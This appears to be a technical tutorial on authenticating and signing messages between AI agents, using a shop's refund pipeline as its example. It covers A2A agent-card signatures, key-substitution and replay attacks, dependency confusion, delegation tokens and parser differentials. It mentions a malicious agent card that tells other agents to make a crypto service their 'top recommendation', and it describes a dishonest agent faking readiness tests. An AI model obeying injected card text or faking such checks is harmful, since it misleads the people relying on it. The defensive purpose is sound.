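These methods work well when one organisation runs both sender and receiver. But suppose the shop wants to ask a parcel carrier's claims agent whether the lamp was damaged in transit. The shop can't inspect the carrier's servers, and the carrier has no reason to join the shop's private authority.

The carrier can publish its public keys at a fixed HTTPS address on its own domain, such as carrier.example/jwks.json. The usual format is a JSON Web Key Set, a list of keys, each with an identifier. DKIM does much the same for email but puts the keys in DNS. The shop now has to trust that the carrier controls its domain registration and web server, and that no public certificate authority has issued a certificate for carrier.example to anyone else.

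The shop also has to know that carrier.example is the carrier's domain. No protocol can supply that fact, so the shop should take the domain from the contract or an invoice, and never from the agent that makes contact.

### What an agent card contains and how its publisher signs it

A2A uses web domains in this way. An agent publishes its card at the path /.well-known/agent-card.json on its domain. As Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, set out, version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields, of which eight are compulsory:

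- name, description and version;
- supportedInterfaces, which holds the addresses where the agent accepts messages;
- capabilities and skills;
- defaultInputModes and defaultOutputModes, the data formats it handles.

The other six are optional. Three (provider, documentationUrl and iconUrl) describe the publisher and its material, two (securitySchemes and securityRequirements) cover how callers must authenticate, and the last is signatures. A card can therefore conform to the standard without a signature, a named organisation or any login requirement.

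Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide on the website of the foundation that hosts the protocol, explains that the signatures field arrived in version 0.3 and that version 1.0 settled how to compute it. A2A uses JSON Web Signature, a general format for signing data. The carrier would sign its card in these steps:

1. It takes the card without the signatures field, because a signature can't cover itself.
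2. It puts the card into canonical form under the rules of RFC 8785, which fix such details as the order of the fields and the spacing. Signer and verifier then work on the same bytes.
3. It writes a "protected header", a small JSON object with the signature algorithm, an identifier for the key (kid) and, usually, the web address of the key set (jku).
4. It encodes the header and the card as text, joins them with a full stop and signs the result. The signature therefore covers the header too.
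5. It adds the header and the signature to the signatures field. This field is a list, so one card can carry signatures from several keys.

To check the card, the shop removes the signatures field, produces the canonical form again, fetches the key set from the jku address, selects the key with the right kid and verifies the signature. The project's Python and JavaScript libraries have functions for this. In the Python version, the developer supplies a list of acceptable algorithms and a function that finds the key, so the developer's code determines whose key the library uses. The library raises an error if the signature is missing or wrong.

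### A key from an address that the card supplies

An attacker can register carrier-claims.example, copy the real carrier's card and replace the message address with their own. They generate a key, sign the altered card, publish the key at carrier-claims.example/jwks.json and put that URL in the jku header. If the shop's function fetches the key from whatever URL is in the jku header, the signature verifies and the support agent sends its questions to the attacker.

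The check shows only that the card's author controls a key at an address the author chose, which is no better than accepting a key attached to the message. The signature covers the jku header, but this doesn't help because the attacker made the signature. Ghumare likewise notes that signing protects the card's integrity, but the operator has to decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

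To make that decision in code, the shop needs its own list of partner domains. The key-finding function should check that the host in the jku address is exactly carrier.example before fetching anything. Otherwise, an attacker can make the server send requests to any address, including machines inside the shop's own network. Checking only the start of the address is not enough, because "https://carrier.example" can be followed by ".attacker.example". The function should also refuse redirects to other hosts. JSON Web Signature makes the jku header optional, so the shop can also pin the carrier's key and use the kid value only to select it.

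Because signatures are optional, there is a second gap. If the shop accepts unsigned cards for compatibility, an attacker can alter a signed card and delete its signatures field. The shop therefore has to record which partners sign their cards and treat a missing signature from any of them as a failure.

Even a correct signature check adds little protection if the shop downloads the card directly from carrier.example and the keys are on the same web server. HTTPS already protects the download, and an intruder who can replace the card can replace the keys too. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider such a takeover of a legitimate domain more serious than a domain that was malicious from the start, because it subverts the trust partners have already given. The signature protects against a takeover only if the carrier keeps its private key somewhere else and the shop has either pinned the public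 key or gets it from a host the intruder doesn't control.

Signatures are more useful when the card comes from a third party. A2A has no standard registry, so agents may find one another through catalogues that someone else runs. If the card is signed and the shop knows the key, the shop can use the catalogue's copy without trusting the operator not to change it. The operator could still supply an old card with a genuine signature, perhaps one that lists an address the carrier has since given up.

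The signature also covers only the card. It does not authenticate the messages that the claims agent sends later, or the shop's agent when it calls the carrier. For the login, A2A relies on existing standards such as OpenID Connect.

### A count of public cards

To find out how many agents publish cards, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sent an HTTPS request to each of 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 index by Common Crawl, a web archive. They found 310 distinct valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

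The count probably understates how many agents use the protocol. Developers often put an agent on a subdomain such as agent.example.com, which a probe of registered domains can miss. The researchers' validator also rejects any card that lacks one of the eight fields required by version 1.0. Older cards hold the agent's address in a url field instead of supportedInterfaces, so the validator would reject them. No such probe can find agents on private company networks.

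The paper does not report how many of the 310 cards were signed, or how many required callers to authenticate, though both would have been easy to count from the collected files. The result shows that public agent cards were rare in 2026, but not how often publishers sign them.

Two reviewers also read all 310 cards and, after settling ten disagreements, labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency service, and its description included an instruction for other agents to make the service their "top recommendation". A signature would not have exposed it, since the service's owner presumably wrote the text.

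### Decentralised identifiers and AgentDID

A domain name ties an agent to a registrar and a web host, and some researchers want agents to keep one identity as they move between platforms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardised decentralised identifiers (DIDs) for this purpose. A DID is a string such as did:agent:1234, and looking it up returns a document containing its public keys. The document's location depends on the type of DID. With did:web, the document is on an ordinary web domain, so the receiver still relies on the registrar and web host. With did:key, the identifier is an encoded public key, so a valid signature proves only that the signer holds the matching private key. Other types store the keys on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

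Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, built a system of the last kind on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. Whoever runs the agent generates two key pairs. The administrative key authorises changes to the agent's DID document, and the operational key signs its everyday messages. Someone who steals the operational key from a running agent can impersonate the agent but can't take over its registration.

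Others can use the DID to recognise the same agent again, but not to find out who runs it. For that, the agent collects verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from an issuer about its origin, model, tools and compliance with regulations. The issuer checks the origin against a trusted registry or against a DID published on a website whose domain ownership has been verified. To check the model, it asks the agent for some text and looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model's developer built in. It checks the tools by calling them.

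To authenticate an agent, the verifying agent sends it a nonce. The agent returns its credentials and the nonce, signed with its operational key. The verifier looks up the agent's DID, checks the signature and the nonce, and then checks that each credential names the agent, hasn't expired, and comes from an issuer on the verifier's own trusted list.

The list of trusted issuers plays the same role as a list of certificate authorities, although the paper's subtitle calls the authentication "trustless". The blockchain prevents any single company from quietly replacing the keys registered under an identifier, but it doesn't help the verifier decide which issuers to trust. The security proof assumes that the issuers and the people who register agents act correctly, and one of the two ways to check an agent's origin depends on domain ownership.

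AgentDID also lets the verifier test whether an agent is currently fit for a task. The verifier can set a short exercise, such as summarising a text and computing its hash, and can compare hashes of the conversation so far. A dishonest agent could pass both tests. It could give the exercise to a more capable system and sign the answer, and it could compute the right hash from a stored transcript while its model works from different text. Xu and colleagues define readiness as behaviour that can be observed from outside, so their proof doesn't rule out either trick. Their experiments measured cost and speed for up to 50 pairs of agents at once and included no attacks. They estimate that a registration on the main Ethereum network would cost less than a dollar.

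| Method | What the receiver stores beforehand | Who could get a false key accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned list | Every sender's public key | Anyone who can edit the list |
| Certificate authority | The authority's public key | The authority, or a thief with its private key |
| SPIFFE | The public key of the service that issues identities | Whoever controls that service, its rules or the platform |
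| Key set on a domain | The sender's domain name | Whoever controls the domain or its web server, or a public authority that issues a wrong certificate |
| DID with credentials | A list of trusted issuers | A trusted issuer, or a thief with the administrative key |

The lamp shop could pin the keys of its own few agents and use the carrier's domain to verify the claims agent. A company that starts and stops hundreds of agents a day would find SPIFFE easier to maintain. Blockchain identifiers make the most sense for agents whose owners share no administrator and don't want to depend on domain names, though somebody still has to choose the issuers.

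### Packages with the same name from another source

Agents also install tools and software packages that other people publish, and a malicious package can undo all the measures above. If an attacker's code runs inside the payments agent, that code can pay refunds without forging any message.

A package's name doesn't show where it came from. Suppose the shop keeps version 1.4 of its refund tool, @lampshop/refund-tool, in a private registry, a server that distributes packages. An attacker learns the name from a leaked log and publishes version 9.0 under the same name in a public registry. The shop's installer queries both registries and chooses the attacker's package because its version number is higher. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, calls this attack dependency confusion and credits Birsan, who demonstrated it in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than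 30 other organisations.

A publisher's signature alone doesn't stop the attack. The attacker can sign version 9.0 with their own key, and the installer will accept it unless it checks which key may publish under that name. Sigstore, a signing service that several package systems now use, ties each signature to a login account or an automated build system and records it in a public log. The signature shows who signed a package but not which registry delivered it.

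McCann, who works for Mashin, describes the company's own system, which adds a second signature from the registry. The publisher signs a manifest that contains the package's name, version and a hash of its contents. When the private registry receives the package, it checks this signature, recomputes the hash and confirms that the publisher may use the @lampshop name. It then signs a statement of acceptance that includes the time and a hash of the manifest. The shop's configuration allows @lampshop packages only from this registry and pins the fingerprint (a hash) of the registry's public key.

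The attacker's version 9.0 may reach the installer with two valid signatures, one from the attacker and one from the public registry. The installer still refuses it, whatever its version number, because the public registry's fingerprint doesn't match the pinned one. The publisher's signature protects against a break-in at the private registry. An attacker there may be able to make the registry sign an altered package, but can't produce the publisher's signature. This helps only if the installer got the publisher's key from somewhere other than that registry.

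McCann offers a proof that the probability of a successful attack is at most the probability that someone compromises the installer's configuration times the probability that they hold the registry's private key. He reaches a probability of zero by assuming that nobody can steal keys. The bound also has a weakness, because his attacker can alter configuration files, and by default the pinned fingerprint is in the same file as the other settings. An attacker who replaces it with the fingerprint of their own registry doesn't need to steal a key. McCann recommends keeping fingerprints in a separate protected file, which prevents this as long as the attacker can't write to that file too.

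The paper is also inconsistent about when the installer checks the registry's signature. The check runs on every installation in one passage but only in a "strict" mode in another. Adopters should make sure the check is on, because the registry's signature has no effect without it.

McCann compared eight package systems, including npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Docker for container images. None of them combines compulsory publisher signatures, a cryptographic identity for each registry, compulsory registry signatures and a check at installation. NuGet, Microsoft's system for .NET, comes closest, but its registry signature is optional and the installer doesn't check it by default. For now, the shop has to depend on configuration. It can set its installer to fetch @lampshop packages only from the private registry, and it can keep a lock file with the hash of every package version it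 has reviewed. McCann objects that if someone removes or overrides such settings, the attack succeeds without warning.

These measures also catch the "rug pull", in which someone modifies a previously safe tool, but only if the tool runs on the shop's own machines. A remote MCP server can change without the shop installing anything. The shop can store a hash of each tool description that an employee approves and refuse the tool if its description changes, but this check won't detect a change in the program's behavior if the description stays the same.

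### NIST's position on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, 27 August 2026) argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Many users instead share their passwords with agents or let agents use their accounts, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted.

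The article is equally critical of API keys and bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them and so don't prove identity. It recommends that companies start with SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0, the standard by which one service grants another limited access. It also points to newer work, including WIMSE, a standard in development for workloads that span several systems, and DPoP, which requires a token's holder to prove possession of a matching private key. Consumer agents are a harder problem, because a company may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is working on credentials for agents, but the work is at an early stage.

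The article draws on comments on NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February concept paper that asked companies how they use agents and what risks worry them. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced its final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Help Net Security reports that they cover signing-key protection, token checks and access by automated services. The guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers. They deal with tokens that grant access, so they don't cover how one agent should sign a message to another.

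On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under the principles every agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record that it can't alter.

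NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet all ten principles. Its cybersecurity centre plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a detailed practice guide. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion article, mentions one demonstration project, outlined in September, on identifying agents in software development. The principles describe what an identity system should achieve, but until the guide appears, companies have to choose the certificates, key directories and registries themselves.

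## Signing messages between agents

The payments agent can now tie a public key to the support agent. Since a signature protects only the bytes it covers, the shop's developers have to decide what the support agent signs.

### The fields of a signed refund request

A minute after the help desk reports the broken lamp, the support agent builds this request:

```
{
  "from": "support-agent",
  "to": "payments-agent",
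  "task": "complaint-2093",
  "action": "refund",
  "args": {"order": "4417", "amount": "85.00",
           "currency": "USD", "payee": "original-card"},
  "issued": 1790863260,
  "expires": 1790870460,
  "nonce": "b81f4c0e97d2a6535e0b7c19f4a8d362",
  "kid": "support-2026-09"
}
```

The message expires after two hours because it may wait in the queue for an hour. The support agent signs the whole message with its Ed25519 private key and adds the signature in a separate field. The table shows what an attacker with access to the queue could do if the signature did not cover one of the fields.

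| Field | Attack that succeeds if the signature leaves it out |
| --- | --- |
| from | The attacker writes in the name of an agent that may refund larger sums, and the payments agent applies that agent's limit |
| to | The attacker sends a copy to the payments agent of the shop's second storefront, which has never seen the nonce and pays $85 again |
| task | The attacker moves the request to another complaint, so complaint 2093 looks unpaid and an employee refunds it by hand |
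| action, args | The attacker changes the amount or the card that receives the money |
| issued | The attacker puts a new time on an old request, which then passes any limit on age |
| expires | The attacker holds the request back for a month and extends its deadline, after the shop has already settled the complaint |
| nonce | The attacker gives each copy a new nonce, and the shop pays once per copy |
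| kid | The attacker points the payments agent to a different key |

A request needs an expiry as well as a nonce. If an attacker holds back a request and delivers it a month later, the payments agent won't have seen its nonce and, without an expiry, would accept it. The issue time lets the payments agent enforce a shorter limit than the sender's deadline.

Even when the signature covers the from field, the payments agent has to look up the kid in its own records and check that the key belongs to the agent named in that field. Otherwise, the stock-keeping agent could write "support-agent" in the from field and sign with its own key, and the signature would verify under that key.

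The key identifier matters least, because pointing to the wrong key normally makes the check fail. The exception is when the receiver also lets the message choose the algorithm. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) describes an attacker who labels a forged message as protected by HMAC and computes the tag using the expected signer's RSA public key as the secret. RSA is an older signature scheme, and anyone can obtain the public key. A careless verifier uses that key as the HMAC secret and accepts the tag. The request above therefore has no algorithm field. The payments agent keeps its own record of which algorithm goes with each key.

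A message can also include a signed reference to an earlier one. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for invented healthcare cases. In one test, a signed insurance claim referred to a particular examination result. When the verifier was given an earlier, also valid result from the same case and examination, it rejected the claim because the reference didn't match. The shop could likewise add a hash of the help desk's original webhook to the refund request, so that nobody could later present a different complaint as the reason for the payment.

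Alshammari and Bahsi list no nonce or expiry among the fields in their signed messages. That suits a system for reviewing past events, but a payments agent that copied the list would be open to replay attacks.

### Two JSON texts with the same meaning

JSON allows many ways to write the same data:

```
{"order":"4417","item":"lamp","amount":85.00}
{ "amount": 85.0, "item": "\u006camp", "order": "4417" }
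```

A JSON parser reads the same order, item and amount from both lines (\u006c is another way to write the letter l). But the bytes differ, so the SHA-256 hashes differ, and a signature on the first line does not verify on the second. This can happen when a queue parses and rewrites a request, or when a web framework does the same to a webhook.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, the text of RFC 8785, give rules that produce a single form:

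- no spaces or line breaks between elements;
- properties in a fixed sorted order, including those in nested objects, while lists keep their order;
- escapes in strings only for quotation marks, backslashes and control characters;
- numbers as JavaScript prints them, so 85.00 becomes 85;
- the result encoded as UTF-8.

Both lines above become {"amount":85,"item":"lamp","order":"4417"}. The support agent signs that form, and the payments agent rebuilds it before checking the signature, so the message can be sent in any layout.

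Numbers need the most care because JavaScript stores them as 64-bit floating-point values, which can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. A payment reference of 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992 in canonical form, so the same signature is valid for both. A payments agent whose parser keeps exact integers could verify one reference and act on the other, unless its canonicalizer rejects such numbers. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long integers as strings and warn that floating-point numbers cause rounding problems with money. This is why the request has "85.00" in quotation marks.

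Strings pass through canonicalization unchanged, so converting one before verification can break the signature. In an example from RFC 8785, a parser that turns "055" into an integer writes it back as "55", and the signature no longer matches. The payments agent should verify the signature first and convert the string afterwards.

An attacker might also exploit a repeated name, as in {"amount":"85.00","amount":"850.00"}. Some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so the code that checks the signature could read $85 while the refund tool reads $850. RFC 8785 forbids repeated names, but many parsers silently drop one of the values before the canonicalizer runs. The payments agent needs a parser that reports duplicates, and it should pass the refund tool the data it verified, never the original text.

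JSON Web Signature avoids canonicalization by encoding the exact bytes as Base64 text and signing that text. People and tools inspecting the queue then see an unreadable string. Signing the encoded text is the less error-prone choice if the shop writes the software at both ends and no tool between them needs to read the request.

### Signing the object or the HTTP request

If the support agent calls the payments agent directly over HTTP, it can sign the HTTP request instead of the JSON object. RFC 9421, the standard by Backman and colleagues, defines how. The signer picks parts of the request, writes them on separate lines in a fixed form called the signature base, and signs the result:

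```
"@method": POST
"@authority": payments.shop.example
"@path": /refunds
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");
  created=1790863260;expires=1790870460;
  nonce="b81f4c0e97d2a653";keyid="support-2026-09"
```

(The last entry is a single line in practice.) The receiver rebuilds these lines from the request it received. Proxies often reorder headers, add new ones or switch HTTP versions, but none of this breaks the signature if the signer chose suitable parts to sign.

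The signature covers a header that contains the body's hash, not the body itself. The payments agent must therefore also hash the body and compare the result with that header. If it checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the $85 request with one for $850 and leave the old hash in the header, and the check will still pass. Backman and colleagues also warn that an attacker can add or change any unsigned header. If the payments agent read the currency from an unsigned header, the attacker could choose the currency.

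An HTTP signature can't be verified if a queue stores only the request body. When the payments agent collects the body an hour later, it doesn't have the method, address and headers that the support agent signed, so it can't rebuild the signature base. Verification also fails if the signature covers the address and a relay forwards the request to a different host name. The queue could store all the signed parts, but the payments agent would then be checking the record of an HTTP request that it never received.

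The signature on a JSON object can still be verified after the object is stored or forwarded, because the object contains everything the signature covers. But the signature doesn't cover the HTTP request that carried the object, so an attacker can send the same object to a different address, or with different headers, and the signature still verifies. The to and action fields make up for this if the payments agent acts on them and ignores conflicting information in the address or headers.

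The signed object is the better choice for the refund pipeline because the pipeline uses a queue. AWS suggests putting the signature in a message attribute, a labelled value that Amazon's queue service stores beside the message. This works, but the signature doesn't cover the other attributes, so the payments agent shouldn't read the sender's name from one. The shop could add an HTTP signature to its direct call to the parcel carrier, where it would also protect the request's address and headers.

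### Shared keys and later disputes

The support agent could protect the same request with an HMAC, but if several agents share one key, the from field proves nothing.

Giving each pair of agents its own secret lets a receiver tell senders apart, but ten agents would need 45 secrets instead of the ten key pairs Ed25519 needs. A pairwise secret also can't settle a dispute over which of the two agents wrote a message, because both hold it.

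If the parcel carrier denies years later that it confirmed breaking the lamp, the shop can use the carrier's Ed25519 signature as evidence only if the shop has kept the carrier's public key and a dated record of whose key it was. An HMAC is adequate between two agents under one owner when there is no outside party to convince.

Neither method proves that a message arrived. Suppose the shop has to report the damage within seven days, and the carrier says it received nothing. The shop's signature shows that the shop wrote the claim, and a success code from the carrier's server shows only that some machine answered. Alshammari and Bahsi accept that a message was received only when the receiver has signed a receipt for it. They do not infer receipt from HTTP status codes or log entries.

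### What A2A leaves unsigned

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, lists four main objects in A2A: the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact, which is whatever the task produces. Each part of a message can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.

In A2A, only the agent card has a field for signatures. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, includes this field in the card's definition. Messages and artifacts have no integrity fields, and A2A relies on the connection to identify the caller. So if the carrier's claims agent sends a damage report through an intermediary, nothing in A2A lets the shop check whether the intermediary edited it.

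The shop can put its signed request in a structured-data part of an A2A message, and an agent can announce that it signs this way by listing a protocol extension on its card. The protection works only with partners who have implemented the same fields and rules. A file that arrives in pieces needs a signature over the hash of the whole file, because signing each piece wouldn't reveal that a piece is missing.

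*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, September 2026) looked for weaknesses in the A2A specification itself. The study used language models to extract 929 statements from version 1.0 and to build a model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. It then searched this model for attacks by parties who follow every rule and turn on every optional safeguard, including signed cards, and reported eleven weaknesses.

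The software proposed 17 candidates, and its own verification step rejected one. The researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, discarded one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. They report a precision of 73.3% (11 of 15) and an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found. The F1 score is correct only if the software missed nothing, which nobody can know without an independent list of weaknesses.

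The team also checked three of the findings in formal models. Each weakness appeared in the models, and the proposed fix removed it there. The team did not attack running A2A systems.

One of the three involves conversations. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and an agent may use everything said in that context when it answers. The protocol ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for contexts. Suppose the carrier's claims agent serves many shops, and a rival shop with its own valid login learns the lamp shop's context identifier and sends a new task under it. The claims agent may then answer with information from the lamp shop's claims, and the rival's text stays in the history for later tasks.

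Long, random identifiers help because the attacker has to know the identifier, but they can leak through logs. A signature doesn't prevent the attack, because the rival can validly sign its own message. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each context and refuse everyone else unless the owner shares the context. The carrier can do this on its own server without waiting for the standard to change.

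### Delegation that loses the person's name

Another weakness appears in chains of agents, and one company can't fix it alone. Suppose a shop employee asks the support agent to recover the cost of the lamp. The support agent passes the task to a claims broker, which passes it to the carrier's agent, which replies that it needs a login to the shop's carrier account. Under A2A, each agent can identify only its immediate caller, so the reply travels back with no record of which agent asked or for whom. The employee sees a request that seems to come from the support agent and supplies the login. A dishonest broker can keep the login and reuse it.

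Lotfi and colleagues reported this weakness and the one about contexts to A2A's maintainers, who responded and are working with them on changes. For delegation, Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the person and every agent in between. They would also tie each credential to one recipient and one key, so that a broker couldn't reuse it. They want the token in the protocol because every agent in the chain has to handle it the same way.

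Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes one such token, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol. Dalugoda, of the company Helixar, has submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft, which the IETF has not adopted. In the shop, the customer-service manager might authorise a session of refund work. An issuing service then creates a token with these parts:

- a header with the token's identifier, its issue and expiry times (24 hours apart by default) and a session identifier;
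- a principal, the person who gave the authority;
- a scope, which describes the intended work in ordinary language and can list permitted tools and a maximum number of hops;
- a chain, which is empty at first.

The issuer signs these parts to produce the root signature σ₀. Each agent that takes on the work then adds a hop *h* to the chain. A hop contains a sequence number, the agent's identifier, a time, a summary of the action and the number of the hop that it follows from. With C for canonicalization under RFC 8785 and *k* for the signing key, the signatures are:

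σ₀ = Sign(*k*, C(header, principal, scope, empty chain))

σₙ = Sign(*k*, C([σ₀, *h*₁ with σ₁, …, *h*ₙ₋₁ with σₙ₋₁, *h*ₙ]))

Each hop's signature therefore covers the root signature, all earlier hops with their signatures, and the new hop. Suppose the support agent adds hop 1, "request refund of $85 on order 4417", and the payments agent adds hop 2, "pay refund". Before paying, the refund tool checks the version, the expiry time, the root signature, the order of the hops, each hop's signature, the number of hops and the session identifier. It can also follow the chain backwards. Hop 2 names the payments agent and points to hop 1. Hop 1 names the support agent and points to 0, which stands for the original authorisation, and the principal field names the manager. The tool needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock.

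The issuer's signature on the root of the chain shows only that the issuer recorded the manager's approval. The shop has to trust the issuer's login system to establish that the approval came from the manager. In version 0.1, the issuer's key also signs every hop, so, as Dalugoda acknowledges, a hop doesn't prove which agent produced it. If every agent holds the issuer's key, any of them can invent an authorisation from the manager. If only the issuer holds it, agents have to contact the issuer for each new hop, and only checking the chain works offline. A planned version 0.2 would give each agent its own key.

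Dalugoda writes that the checks detect a removed hop, but they do so only when a later hop covers it. Anyone who holds the token can delete the last hop, and the rest will still verify. A dishonest agent could use this to hide the agent that gave it the work. The delegation evidence in Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype is a better pattern, because its verifier checks the intended recipient from one grant to the next and also checks whether the grants belong to the message.

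The HDP token isn't tied to one refund request either, so someone could copy it and attach it to another request in the same session. The shop can close this gap by adding a hash of the token to the fields that the support agent signs with its own key. The payments agent would then know which agent asked for the refund and which authorisation it relied on. Its own code would still have to check the request against the token's scope, because HDP records limits without enforcing them. The scope has no field for an amount, so a $100 limit would appear only as text in the description.

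## Checking a message before a model reads it

At 15:01 the payments agent's server takes the $85 request out of the queue, an hour after the support agent signed it. Anyone with access to the queue could have written the text, so before the payments agent's model reads any of it, ordinary code has to establish who sent it and whether the shop should act on it.

### The order of the checks

The code works through the request in this order and stops at the first failure:

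1. Size. It refuses any message above a fixed limit, perhaps 64 kilobytes. The refund request takes up less than one kilobyte, and a message of several gigabytes could exhaust the server's memory.
2. Parsing. A strict parser turns the bytes into data. The code refuses the message if a field is missing, unexpected or of the wrong type.
3. Key and algorithm. It looks up "support-2026-09" in the server's own configuration, which lists the key, its algorithm and the agent that owns it. It refuses an unknown identifier, or a from field that names a different agent.
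4. Signature. It rebuilds the canonical form and verifies the signature.
5. Recipient and task. The to field must name this payments agent, and complaint 2093 must exist in the shop's records and concern order 4417.
6. Freshness and nonce. The issue time must not be in the future, the expiry must not have passed, and the nonce must be new. The code records the nonce in the same step.
7. Permission. The shop's rules must allow the support agent to order a refund of this size, and no earlier refund may have settled the complaint.
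8. The model. Only now does the model read the text.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) specifies a protocol in which messages carry evidence for their claims, and it requires checks in almost the same order. A PCM verifier stops at a bad signature, so it does not check the claims in a forged message.

The code checks the nonce after the signature so that an attacker can't use up a genuine request's nonce with a forged message. An attacker who can read the queue could copy the nonce from a waiting request into a forged message and get that message delivered first. If the code recorded nonces before verifying signatures, it would refuse the forged message but then also refuse the genuine request as a replay.

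When a signature covers a message's canonical form, the receiver has to parse the message before checking the signature, because it needs the parsed contents to rebuild that form. The parser therefore handles input from unknown senders and needs limits on both size and nesting. Ghosh allows 128 levels of nesting. If the sender instead signs the exact bytes as Base64 text, the receiver can verify them before parsing the contents.

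The configuration in step 3 must reach the server by a route that the attacker doesn't control. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) covers relays between an agent and its model provider that alter the provider's responses. Its signature check gives no protection if the same relay also supplies the receiver's pinned key or the policy that requires signatures. Likewise, the shop shouldn't distribute its key list through the queue that the keys protect. The server should also test each key when loading it. Ghosh points out that many Ed25519 libraries accept a few degenerate public keys, called small-order keys, under which a forged signature verifies for any message.

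### Three requests in one queue

The genuine request is 3,600 seconds old at 15:01 and expires 3,600 seconds later. It passes every check, the code records its nonce, and the model reads it.

An attacker has copied the request, and the server collects the copy at 15:10. The copy passes the first five checks because its bytes are identical, and it hasn't expired. But its nonce is already in the record, so the code refuses it. After 16:01, the expiry check alone would stop it.

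The third request is also genuine, but the support agent signed it for the payments agent of the shop's second storefront. The attacker has copied it into the first storefront's queue, hoping both will pay. The signature verifies, but the `to` field identifies another agent, so the code refuses the request at step 5 and doesn't record the nonce. If the two storefronts share one nonce database, recording the nonce would make the second storefront refuse the genuine request. Ghosh's protocol has the same rule.

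### One signed message, two readings

Two programs can read the same signed bytes differently. An attacker can exploit this if the code that checks a value reads it differently from the tool that acts on it. A repeated field name is one example, and Ghosh found several more while testing PCM.

| Text in the message | One reading | Another reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `http://0127.0.0.1/` | A common system function treats the leading zero as octal and gets 87.0.0.1 | The macOS address resolver gets 127.0.0.1 |
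| `http://a.example\@b.example/` | A browser connects to a.example | A generic URL parser finds the host b.example |
| `http://[::1]@api.example.com/` | With one Python release, a verifier accepted the message in full | With another, it left the claim about the host unproven |
| `1e400` | One JSON parser reports an error | Another returns infinity |

Suppose the refund request includes the address of a photograph of the broken lamp, which the support agent copied from the customer's complaint, and the address contains the first example. The code that checks whether the address is outside the shop's network reads it as 87.0.0.1 and approves it. The download tool runs on a Mac and connects to 127.0.0.1, the Mac itself, where internal services may answer without a login. The signature is valid throughout. If the last example appears in an expiry field, a receiver that reads it as infinity will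 treat the request as never expiring.

Ghosh's remedy is to accept a value only in a simple form that all common programs interpret the same way. An IPv4 address must be four decimal numbers without leading zeros, and a host name must use plain ASCII characters. Whole numbers must lie within the range that JavaScript represents exactly. The parser rejects repeated names, invalid UTF-8 and numbers too large for a 64-bit floating-point value. In PCM, an ambiguous address only leaves the claim that depends on it unproven, but the shop can refuse the request. The shop's code should also build a new address from the parts it has checked and pass that to the download tool, so the tool never interprets the original text.

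Ghosh compared two separately written verifiers. On the first full run, the verifiers disagreed on 5 of 879 messages, all because of numbers like 1e400. After Ghosh added the rule about large numbers, the two agreed on all 926 messages in the final set. Both verifiers came from the same project, so they could still share a misreading. The project publishes 187 test messages with expected results, which other developers can use to check their own verifiers.

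### Remembering nonces across restarts and replicas

The server has to remember a nonce for as long as it would accept the message. The support agent's requests are valid for 7,200 seconds, and an allowance of 300 seconds covers servers whose clocks differ. At a peak of 20 requests a second, the record would hold

20 × 7,500 = 150,000 nonces.

Each nonce takes 16 bytes. With the sender's name, the expiry time and an index, a database might use 200 bytes per entry, or 30 megabytes in total.

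PCM's defaults are smaller. A receiver accepts messages up to 300 seconds old and stores at most 4,096 nonces per sender, enough for about 13.7 messages a second. Above that rate, it discards the sender's oldest nonce and then refuses any message from that sender whose timestamp is no later than the discarded one's. Replays still fail, but at 20 messages a second the record goes back only 205 seconds, so the receiver would also refuse a genuine message that arrived four minutes late. The refund pipeline couldn't use these defaults, because the receiver would refuse every request that had waited an hour in the queue.

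A server that keeps nonces only in memory loses them when it restarts, and an attacker can then replay old messages. PCM prevents this by refusing any message signed before the current record was created, so the sender has to ask again. This causes little trouble when agents call each other directly, but in the refund pipeline it would discard everything waiting in the queue. The shop therefore needs to store its nonces in a database that survives a restart.

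The same problem arises when the shop runs two copies of the payments agent with separate records, because an attacker can send the replay to the other copy. Ghosh's proof that a receiver accepts each message at most once assumes that all copies share one record. The reference software keeps a separate record in each process, so its operators have to send all of a sender's messages to the same copy.

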